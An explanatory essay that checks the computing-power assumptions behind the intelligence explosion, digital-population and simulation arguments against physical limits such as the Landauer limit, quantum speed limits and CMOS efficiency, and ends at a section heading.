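# Computational limits on simulating brains and worlds, and the arguments about superintelligence and digital minds that assume them

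## What the arguments claim and where computing power enters

Several well-known arguments about the future of minds depend on how much computing people or their successors will be able to do. According to the intelligence explosion argument, AI systems that improve AI systems could quickly push machine intelligence far past the human level. A related argument is that digital minds, which run on computers, could come to vastly outnumber biological ones. The simulation argument raises the possibility that people alive today are already digital minds.

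All of these arguments compare the computing power that somebody could have with the computing power needed for a brain, a researcher or a convincing world. Both quantities are uncertain, often by factors of a thousand or more. How much this uncertainty weakens an argument depends on the size of the gap between the two quantities, which varies greatly from one argument to the next.

### The intelligence explosion

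The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

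Good also estimated the hardware needed. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a person. He expected computers to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but since the brain's billions of neurons all work at once, he thought the machine would probably have to be massively parallel too. He was unsure of this, because a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than the brain performs. He also guessed, with no machines to test it on, that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, one of twice the cost could be ultraintelligent. Good (1962) had already suggested that a machine with the infant Newton's latent intelligence would cost only a small percentage more than one with an ordinary baby's. If these guesses are right, an intelligence explosion needs little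 extra hardware once machines reach the human level.

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He noted that from 1960 to 1990 the computers AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions per second, and the field made little progress. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. Moravec estimated the whole brain's power at about 100 trillion instructions per second and expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. His book chapter *Power and Presence*, from the same period, states the claim about pace without qualification.

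In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the smartest human as the smartest human is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis could fail if each gain produces a smaller one. For example, if a 10% gain leads to 5% in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about a fifth.

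Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which computing enters directly. Suppose processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and on paper infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process somewhere. He also disagreed with Moravec about what limits the pace. On Moravec's view, a wrong estimate of the brain's computing means a wrong date for everything that follows, but Chalmers, writing in 2010, thought the biggest bottleneck was software, which makes enough hardware only one of the conditions.

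### Very large digital populations

Raising and educating each person takes about two decades, but a trained program can be copied. Moravec noted that developers spent months or years training the speech programs of the 1990s, after which each customer's copy was "born" fully educated. If a program is a mind, or does the work of one, the number of copies can grow as fast as people add hardware to run them.

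Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered the same possibility for human brains and wrote that the economic impact of "copyable brains" could be immense. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. But the population argument does not depend on copying brains, and a version of it already applies to existing AI. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They used "worker" as a measure of output, so their estimate does not imply that the workers would be separate minds, or that any minds would be involved.

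### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, asked what a "posthuman" civilisation might do with its computers, meaning one that has most of the technology that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. It might run ancestor simulations: simulations of past human history whose simulated people are conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of the following is true:

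- Almost no civilisations at the human level survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reasoning is a short piece of algebra. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. Each simulation contains about as many people as one real history, so the number of people cancels out, and the fraction of observers who live in simulations is

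f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If N is very large, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is close to zero. Computing power matters because it limits N. Bostrom calls his pages on computing "not philosophically necessary", which seems to understate their importance. Suppose half of all civilisations became posthuman, half of those were interested, and each interested one could run only four simulations. Then half of all observers would live in simulations, and all three of Bostrom's alternatives would be false. The argument works only if each simulation takes little enough computing power for N to be very large.

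Bostrom says that if a fraction x of all such observers live in simulations, and you cannot tell from your experience whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should equal x. He suggested dividing your confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives, and did not conclude that we probably are simulated.

### Operations, emulation and the hardware a mind can run on

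An operation is whatever step an analyst treats as basic, such as a logical switch, a machine instruction or a sum. The usual unit in recent work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic operation on a number stored with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. Because the figures are large, writers give them as powers of ten (10^14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros) and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

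Moravec counted instructions and Bostrom counted unspecified "operations". Neither is quite the same as a FLOP, which itself consists of many simpler logical steps, so comparing figures in these units can introduce an error. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, stresses that besides FLOP/s, a machine needs enough memory, and fast enough connections to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy. It also needs the right software, which may be very hard to create. Carlsmith's central estimate, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, assumes the machine has all of these.

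What the computer must compute depends on how closely it must copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from emulation, which also mimics the internal causes. In their strict definition, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its rule is also the same, apart from a relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would meet this strict standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom settle for a copy that behaves within the range expected of the original.

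The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

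By these definitions, "ancestor simulation" is a slightly misleading name. Bostrom's scenario requires emulating the brains in fine detail, while their surroundings only have to be simulated well enough to look right.

Bostrom also needs to assume substrate-independence, the idea that a mind can run on any suitable hardware, silicon as well as neurons. His version is fairly weak. He claims only that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the brain's computational processes in enough detail, not that any program that behaves like a person is conscious. In a draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), his example of enough detail was the level of individual neurons. In the published version, it is the level of individual synapses, the connections between neurons, which are far more numerous. The philosophical assumption about how much detail consciousness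 requires therefore helps determine how much computing power a simulation would need.

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not need this assumption. Chalmers defines intelligence, for his purposes, by behaviour, so a machine that designs better machines counts as intelligent whether or not it has experiences. How much work digital populations would do does not depend on the assumption either, but whether they could suffer depends on whether they can be conscious.

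None of this shows that the computing is practical. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even if a computer could in principle calculate everything a brain does, the calculation might still not be feasible.

### The shared formula

All three arguments use some version of one division:

number of minds = computing available × share devoted to them ÷ computing per mind

Carlsmith lists the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and thinks it plausible that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. If the software existed and the memory sufficed, the whole machine could run 40,000 digital minds at the low end of that range and four at the high end.

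In the argument for an intelligence explosion, the minds are AI researchers. Chalmers mentions in a note that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had discussed a rapidly growing population of them, alongside the speed explosion. Running minds faster leaves less computing power for running more of them, since a mind that runs ten times as fast needs ten times the FLOP/s. To estimate the number of digital workers, Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the estimate for OpenAI, divides the amount of text that AI systems process in a day by the amount that a human worker gets through in reading, thinking and writing.

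Simulated people need somewhere to live, so for them the formula gets another term:

number of worlds = computing available × share devoted to them ÷ (people per world × computing per mind + computing for the surroundings)

Bostrom assumes that simulating the surroundings takes very little computing power. A simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars as rough summaries, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks through a microscope, a technique now often called on-demand rendering. The human senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, and supplying that input takes little computation compared with simulating the brain that receives it. He makes an exception for computers inside the simulated world, which might have to be simulated continuously, down to their individual logic elements. If he is right about the rest, the extra term is negligible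 and the estimate depends only on the brains.

### Bostrom's numbers, multiplied out

Bostrom estimates the computation needed to simulate the mental history of humankind by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. The low figure for a brain comes from scaling up an estimate for the retina, and the high one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire.

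A hundred billion people living 50 years make 5 × 10^12 years of life, or 1.5 × 10^20 seconds. Multiplying by the operations per second needed to simulate a brain gives 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations. Bostrom's footnote gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is too low by a factor of 15. The error dates from the 2001 draft, which counted only 3 million seconds in a year and gave 10^32 to 10^35, also too low for its inputs. For publication, Bostrom corrected the length of the year and raised the answer tenfold to match, which left the original error in place.

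The other side of his comparison is a computer with the mass of a large planet, doing 10^42 operations per second, a rough figure from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury. The table uses the corrected products. Its last row adds a brain that requires much more computing power, 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith thought there was a less than 10% chance that matching the brain's performance would take more than that.

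| Operations per second for one brain | Operations for all of human history | Time on the planet-sized computer | Histories per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 15 billionths of a second | about 67 million |
| 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^37 | 15 millionths of a second | about 67,000 |
| 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^41 | 0.15 seconds | about 7 |

Bostrom wrote that the machine could simulate all of human history by using less than a millionth of its power for one second. He made a multiplication error, and the correct figure is at most about 15 millionths. The error does not change his conclusion, and he had already said that being wrong by several orders of magnitude would not matter much.

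### Margin

The useful measure here is the margin, the number of orders of magnitude by which the computing power assumed to be available exceeds what an argument needs. In one year the planet-sized computer does about 3 × 10^49 operations. Simulating one human history takes 1.5 × 10^37 operations, using the high end of Bostrom's range for the computing power a brain requires. The margin is therefore a little over 12 orders of magnitude, though the arithmetic slip had made it look like a little over 13.

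The simulation argument needs more than one simulated history, however. Suppose that only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and only one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations. For 99% of observers to live in simulations, each interested civilisation must run about a million histories, which takes up six of the 12 orders of magnitude. If the civilisation also devotes only a millionth of its computing to the project, that takes up nearly all of the remaining six, at least for one machine in one year. Running the machine for a thousand years restores three, and Bostrom imagines civilisations with astronomical numbers of such machines. This leaves a lot of room, though some of it depends on that assumption about the number of machines.

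A large margin protects an argument against wrong numbers, but much less against a wrong idea of what has to be computed. Bostrom says that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is obviously infeasible without radically new physics. If convincing surroundings required anything close to that, a margin of twelve orders of magnitude would not be enough. And if computers cannot be conscious at all, the argument fails regardless of how much computing power is available.

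Moravec's forecast had no margin, because he reckoned that the largest supercomputers of 1998 fell short of the brain by a factor of up to a hundred, and he relied on growth to close the gap. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalls an earlier estimate of 10 trillion operations per second for the brain, a tenth of the figure he used in 1998. A tenfold error shifts the forecast date by a little over three years if computing power doubles every year, and by nearly seven if it doubles every two years, the older pace he describes. Errors of that size are tolerable in a forecast for "the 2020s" but too large for a claim about the next five years.

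### Possible in the end, or possible within years

Bostrom makes no assumption about when civilisation will reach the posthuman stage, and says his argument works equally well if it takes hundreds of thousands of years. The argument depends on how much computing physics and engineering eventually permit, so a shortage of chips this decade does not affect it.

The intelligence explosion is harder to separate from timing, because speed is part of the claim. Chalmers is deliberately cautious, allowing "centuries" for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after that, though he remarks that "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. The shorter the period, the less the ultimate limits of computing matter and the more the claim depends on which machines people can build, power and pay for in that time. One can consistently believe that an explosion is physically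 possible but will not happen within ten years of the first human-level machine.

Claims about digital populations are of both kinds. The estimate for OpenAI concerned hardware the company already had, so a hundredfold error would reduce tens of millions of workers to hundreds of thousands. The same error in a claim about planet-sized computers would still leave room for far more minds than there have ever been people.

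## Physical limits on how much can be computed

Nobody has designed a planet-sized computer in detail, but physics limits what one could do. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change and how much it can store. Present machines are very far from these limits. The arguments about digital minds depend on what someone could actually build, which in turn depends on more ordinary problems such as getting rid of heat.

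### The cost of erasing a bit

Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one. The basic laws of physics carry different states to different states, so the difference must survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. The number of possible arrangements of the surroundings therefore doubles. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of that number, so it rises by k ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to

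1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

This is the Landauer limit, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, who published it in 1961. John von Neumann had earlier guessed that every logical operation must dissipate this much energy. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so, as Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give an output of 0, while a NOT gate loses none.

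At 300 K, a joule of energy can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so a machine using all of it could erase about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second. To radiate the heat away at 300 K, the machine would need as much surface area as a sphere about 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit.

### Why an erasure is not a FLOP

With conventional electronics, that figure corresponds to far fewer than 10^47 FLOP/s, because one FLOP takes many switching steps and each step uses much more energy than the Landauer limit.

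In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the energy per transistor switch and the number of switches per FLOP for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all chips. Each switch must use enough energy to stand out from thermal noise, and they put the minimum between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. That means at least 30 switches per FLOP, and control circuitry could raise the number to 3,000. Charging the wires between transistors takes additional energy. Their central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule at 4-bit precision, about 75,000 times fewer than the number of bit erasures possible per joule at the Landauer limit.

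The table applies these efficiencies to the whole output of the Sun. The H100 is a data-centre processor made by Nvidia.

| What the Sun's output runs | Per joule | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| Bit erasures at the Landauer limit, 300 K | 3.5 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| Best possible CMOS, 4-bit FLOP | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^42 |
| Best possible CMOS, 16-bit FLOP | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^41 |
| H100 processors, 16-bit FLOP | 1.4 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^38 |

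The 10^47 figure could be too low for a reversible computer, though. Such a machine avoids erasing information, so the Landauer limit does not directly restrict how many operations it can perform. Lloyd gives the example of a gate with three inputs, X, Y and Z. It leaves X and Y unchanged and flips Z only if X and Y are both 1. If Z starts at 0, it ends up as X AND Y, and no information is lost because X and Y are still there. Engineers can build any logical circuit from this gate.

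The drawback is that intermediate results pile up. Charles Bennett, another IBM physicist, showed in 1973 that a computer can clear them by copying its answer and then running the whole calculation backwards. This takes extra time and memory, and some erasure is still unavoidable. Correcting an error turns several possible faulty states into one correct state, which loses information. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, adds that a computer may be unable to undo the effects of taking in information from a disorderly outside world.

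### Energy and speed

A computing step has to take a system from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, found the shortest time in which this can happen. *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives the proof in a few lines:

1. Describe the starting state as a combination of energy levels E_n, measured from the lowest, with weights p_n that add up to 1.
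2. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one has a real part, the sum of p_n cos(E_n t/ħ), and an imaginary part, minus the sum of p_n sin(E_n t/ħ). The states are perfectly distinguishable only when both parts are zero. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.
3. For any x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Set x = E_n t/ħ and take the weighted average over all the levels.
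4. When the overlap is zero, the cosine and sine terms vanish and leave 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), where E is the average energy. So t is at least πħ/2E, and the system can take at most 2E/(πħ) steps per second.

Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer whose entire mass is available as energy. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Splitting the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs proportionately slower.

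No ordinary computer could come close to this limit, since nearly all its energy is locked up in the mass of its particles. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the limit exactly. The qualifying states are highly constrained and exclude any system in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10^40 operations per second if each of its roughly 10^25 atomic nuclei stored a bit and electromagnetic forces did the switching. That is ten orders of magnitude below the limit, even though it assumes control over every nucleus.

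These limits apply to the "speed explosion" that Chalmers described, in which each doubling of processor speed halves the time to the next. Sandberg notes that above about 10^15 transitions per second, the energies exceed those of molecular bonds and a molecular computer starts to break up. The H100 runs at 1.83 × 10^9 cycles per second, so its speed could double about 19 times before reaching that rate. Heat would probably set a lower limit. Sandberg calculates that a cubic centimetre holding 10^12 bits, switching at that rate and erasing a bit each time, would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporise.

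### Memory

The limit on memory follows from similar reasoning. Anything confined to a region of radius R must have a wavelength no longer than roughly R, and quantum mechanics then gives it an energy of at least about ħc/R, where c is the speed of light. A region containing energy E has room for only about ER/ħc such units, and the number of bits it can store is roughly proportional. The exact result is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein:

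bits ≤ 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound limits the information a sphere can hold to 2.6 × 10^43 bits times its mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. A proton could hold at most 44 bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, but this is a loose limit. Lloyd estimated the memory of the same kilogram by counting the states available to it as radiation, and got 2 × 10^31 bits. Even reaching that lower figure would require turning the computer into something like a thermonuclear explosion, at nearly 600 million degrees.

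Solid matter offers much less storage, but still plenty. The engineer Eric Drexler estimated that molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit, including the reading equipment. A kilogram of diamond would then store 5 × 10^24 bits. Moravec guessed in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that the information in a human brain fits in fewer than 10^15 bits. If he was anywhere near right, storing minds would take little material compared with running them.

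### Designs on paper

Bostrom mentions Lloyd's ceiling only in a footnote, and bases his argument on two lower figures that he thinks are achievable without new physics. These are 10^21 instructions per second for Drexler's design for a computer the size of a sugar cube, and Bradbury's 10^42 for the planet-sized computer. If an instruction counts as a FLOP, the sugar cube would match a million brains at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. But its size excludes cooling and power supply. If each instruction erased a single bit at 300 K, the cube would give off about 3 watts, which is easy to remove. With a thousand erasures per instruction, it would give off 3 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre.

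Heat is a much bigger problem for a planet-sized computer. An object the size of Jupiter with a surface at 300 K radiates about 3 × 10^19 watts, enough to erase roughly 10^40 bits per second. To perform 10^42 operations per second, it would have to erase fewer than one bit per hundred operations, run hotter, or spread radiators far out into space. The best conventional chips that Ho and colleagues think possible would reach only about 10^35 FLOP/s on the same power.

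At that speed, and at the high end of Bostrom's range for the brain, the machine could simulate about 280,000 human histories in a year. His margin for simulating one history in a year therefore falls from a little over 12 orders of magnitude to between 5 and 6. If only one civilisation in ten thousand runs simulations, each of those must simulate about a million histories for 99% of observers to be simulated. The argument still holds, because the civilisation could run the machine for longer or build more of them. But without reversible computing, 10^42 operations per second is reasonable for a computer powered by a star's entire output and much too high for a planetary one.

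In a mailing-list post, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) called Jupiter-sized computers obsolete. He argued that such a computer would melt if it used all of a star's power, and would waste most of its energy pumping coolant. He preferred to build the computer around the star. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes this design but lists waste heat and radiation among the unsolved problems.

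Sandberg's 1999 study describes both kinds of machine. "Zeus" is a diamond-like sphere 9,000 km in radius, with 1.8 times the Earth's mass. It consists mostly of communication links, with a thin outer layer of processors. Sandberg keeps it at 4 K, where it can radiate only 10^10 watts, enough to remove the heat from 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures per second. He puts its speed at up to 10^49 operations per second, but his inputs give a much lower figure. A layer 1,350 metres deep would hold about 5 × 10^28 processing nodes 0.3 millimetres across, not the 5 × 10^37 he states. At one operation per picosecond each, they would perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg adds that each node could contain many processors, so the total could be much higher. Even at the corrected speed, Zeus could erase only one bit for every 200 million operations, so its computation would have to be almost perfectly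 reversible.

The other design, "Uranos", is a swarm of computers and solar collectors around a Sun-like star, at the Earth's distance. Sandberg calculates 7.9 × 10^45 bit erasures per second from 3 × 10^25 watts of usable power. His stated efficiency of 30% should give four times that power, or about 3 × 10^46 erasures per second. Either way, Uranos could erase more than ten trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus. Material would not be an obvious obstacle, because by Sandberg's figures the solar system has 1.7 × 10^26 kg of matter outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium, so using the Sun's full output would mean only about 2 watts per kilogram.

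### Heat, distance and errors

Big computers overheat because they produce heat throughout their volume but lose it only through their surface. For a sphere that produces P watts per cubic metre and has a surface temperature T, setting the heat produced equal to the heat radiated gives a maximum radius of 3σT⁴/P, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this formula at 3,600 K, about the temperature at which molecular matter melts. The maximum radius is 29 centimetres at 100 watts per cubic centimetre, which is comparable to present processors, and 2 kilometres at the power density of a human brain. Pumping coolant to the surface helps, but the pipes take up room and push the processors further apart.

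Running reversible hardware slowly helps more. In the same post, Sandberg takes a design limited to a radius of 470 metres and slows it to 3% of full speed, which cuts its heat output a thousandfold. The radius can then grow to 470 kilometres, and the larger machine does about 30 million times as much computing in total. He still concludes that a Jupiter-sized computer would be hard to build, and that any that exist are either reversible or mostly storage.

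Larger computers also have longer signal delays. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 km, so its parts could stay in step at only 25 cycles per second. To stay in step at a billion cycles per second, a computer can be no more than tens of centimetres across. A large population of minds could avoid most of the delay if each mind ran in its own compact region. For a single fast mind spread through the whole planet, which could not avoid the delay this way, Sandberg suggests a layered organisation with quick local processes under slow global ones, somewhat as human reflexes work without waiting for conscious thought.

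Errors make Lloyd's ceiling harder to reach. Each correction sends entropy out through the computer's surface, which can carry it away only at a limited rate, even at 600 million degrees. Lloyd finds that his one-kilogram, laptop-sized machine must make fewer than one error per ten billion operations to avoid overheating. At that error rate, it would need a power throughput of 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Errors are much less of a problem at ordinary temperatures. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier protecting it, and a reversible computer needs no extra energy to run with a high barrier.

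Memory access also limits computing speed. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second takes over 3,000 years (Lloyd says about 10,000), so a computer with that much memory needs a huge number of parallel connections. Gravity limits the computer's size. Sandberg estimates that it would crush the chemical bonds in a solid diamond sphere much more than 9,700 km in radius.

### How close current chips are

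An H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit FLOP, roughly 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could gain only a little over two of those eight orders of magnitude in energy efficiency. Their central figure is a 207-fold improvement on the H100, with a standard deviation of about a factor of five either way.

Wires account for much of the difficulty. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and its capacitance per unit of length, and the latter has hardly changed since 2007. Shrinking the transistors does not fix this problem. The estimate also depends on numerical precision, since multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy as multiplying 4-bit ones.

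Energy efficiency in graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, or until the early 2040s counting from the H100's release in 2022. Recent progress in the underlying transistors looks slower. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's new chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the 2-nanometre chip the company announced in 2021, and could reach the market in about five years. Doubling every 2.7 years would have given a 3.6-fold gain between the two announcements. The comparison is rough, because processors also gain efficiency from better design and lower-precision arithmetic.

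For an intelligence explosion within a few years of the first human-level machine, the CMOS limit matters far more than Lloyd's. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, on 700 watts. At the CMOS limit, the same work would take 3 to 4 watts. A given power supply could then run about 200 times as many digital minds, but further growth would need more power or a different kind of chip.

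Laboratory devices can get much closer to the Landauer limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip. But it works at −269°C, where the minimum is over 70 times lower than at room temperature, and even a perfect refrigerator would use more than 70 joules to move each joule of heat from there into a warm room. Including refrigeration, a flip on Earth would therefore use at least five times the room-temperature limit, and more with a real refrigerator. The device is also a single bit, without the wires and logic that account for most of a processor's energy use.

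### Reversible computing in 2025 and 2026

Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate, so these could in principle exceed the CMOS ceiling. A conventional chip turns nearly all the energy it uses to charge a transistor into heat. A reversible chip is designed to return the charge to the power supply for reuse. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, explains that this requires reversible logic because the charge can flow back only if the circuit un-computes the result it was holding. Losing information in a real circuit therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is far more than the Landauer limit, so reversible logic could save energy long before chips approach that limit.

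The savings depend on running the chips slowly. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, co-founder of the start-up Vaire Computing, as saying that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. Twice as many chips at half the speed would then do the same work for half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that this suits AI, because its calculations can often run in parallel. It suits large digital populations for the same reason, but it does not help a single mind think faster.

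Vaire has built the most prominent test chip, Ice River. In May, Kahn (2025) reported the company's claim, based on initial tests, that its components could halve the electricity many computations need. In a later test, described in Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is ordinary energy use divided by actual use, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which fits the Science News figure.

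That is far short of the thousandfold reductions in the planet-sized designs. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had deliberately kept the logic on its first chip simple and unoptimised, and was aiming for competitive performance with the second. Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still describes the company's early silicon as a proof of concept. Reversible logic is slower, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that converting a conventional design to it will also make the chip larger. The principle works in silicon, but nobody has shown that it scales to a whole processor.

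### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argued that an advanced civilisation might therefore store its energy until the very distant future and do its computing then. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offer it as a possible reason we see no aliens.

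Background radiation left over from the early universe now has a temperature of about 3 K. In about 1.4 trillion years it will fall to roughly 3 × 10^-30 K, a floor set by the accelerating expansion of the universe. A civilisation that sheds its waste heat into that background could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits per joule as it could today. Some researchers argue that even a civilisation with reversible computers would have this reason to wait, because it must still erase bits to correct errors and to clear new memory.

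The 10^30 multiplier is an extreme case even by their own account. Near the final temperature, the civilisation would have to wait about 10^17 years after each erasure for the heat to dissipate. Their more realistic machine runs at 10^-8 K, where a joule can erase about 300 million times as many bits as at 3 K.

Bennett, who showed how to compute reversibly, replied with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They agree that erasure is unavoidable and that the entropy has to go somewhere, but deny that it has to go into the background radiation. Any system with less than its maximum entropy can absorb some, and the universe is full of such systems. For example, a heat engine running between two bodies at different temperatures can power erasures, with the entropy going into the colder body, until the temperatures are equal. The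 number of bits erased is the total rise in the two bodies' entropy divided by k ln 2. This number does not depend on the background temperature, so waiting for the background to cool gains nothing.

To reproduce the original result, Bennett and colleagues had to assume an odd energy store that can supply a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy. Sandberg and colleagues had noticed that erasure could use an ordered reservoir instead of energy, but they supposed that making one would take work unless the civilisation found it "naturally untapped". Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that untapped reservoirs are everywhere, and this seems right.

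Waiting could still allow more computation in one situation, when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used it until everything is at a single temperature. The only resource left is then the temperature difference between that matter and the cooling background. The number of further erasures this allows grows as the background cools, but a civilisation that uses up each small difference as it appears gets almost none of them. Bennett and colleagues are less sure that even this holds in a realistic expanding universe, because their model represents the expansion only as a falling temperature.

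The dispute matters for claims about how many minds could ever exist, where a factor of 10^30 would outweigh every other uncertainty. Bostrom's argument doesn't need that factor. Over ten billion years at its present output, the Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules. With the best conventional chips and without waiting, that energy would power about 6 × 10^59 FLOP, enough to simulate about 4 × 10^22 human histories at the high end of his range for the brain's computation.

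## Neuroscience estimates of the computing a brain needs

All these counts of simulated histories assume a figure for the computing one brain needs, which nobody knows well. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports in its survey *Brain performance in FLOPS* that published estimates range from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The group has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

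This spread comes partly from poor measurement. Most estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain fall between 10^14 and 10^15, a factor of ten. For the average firing rate, authors have used values from about 0.1 to 100 spikes per second, a factor of a thousand. The rest of the spread comes mainly from disagreement about what the computer has to do. A model that follows the chemistry inside every cell has to include almost all of the brain's biology, most of which is unnecessary for a program that only has to see as well as a person.

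### Matching abilities and reproducing a brain

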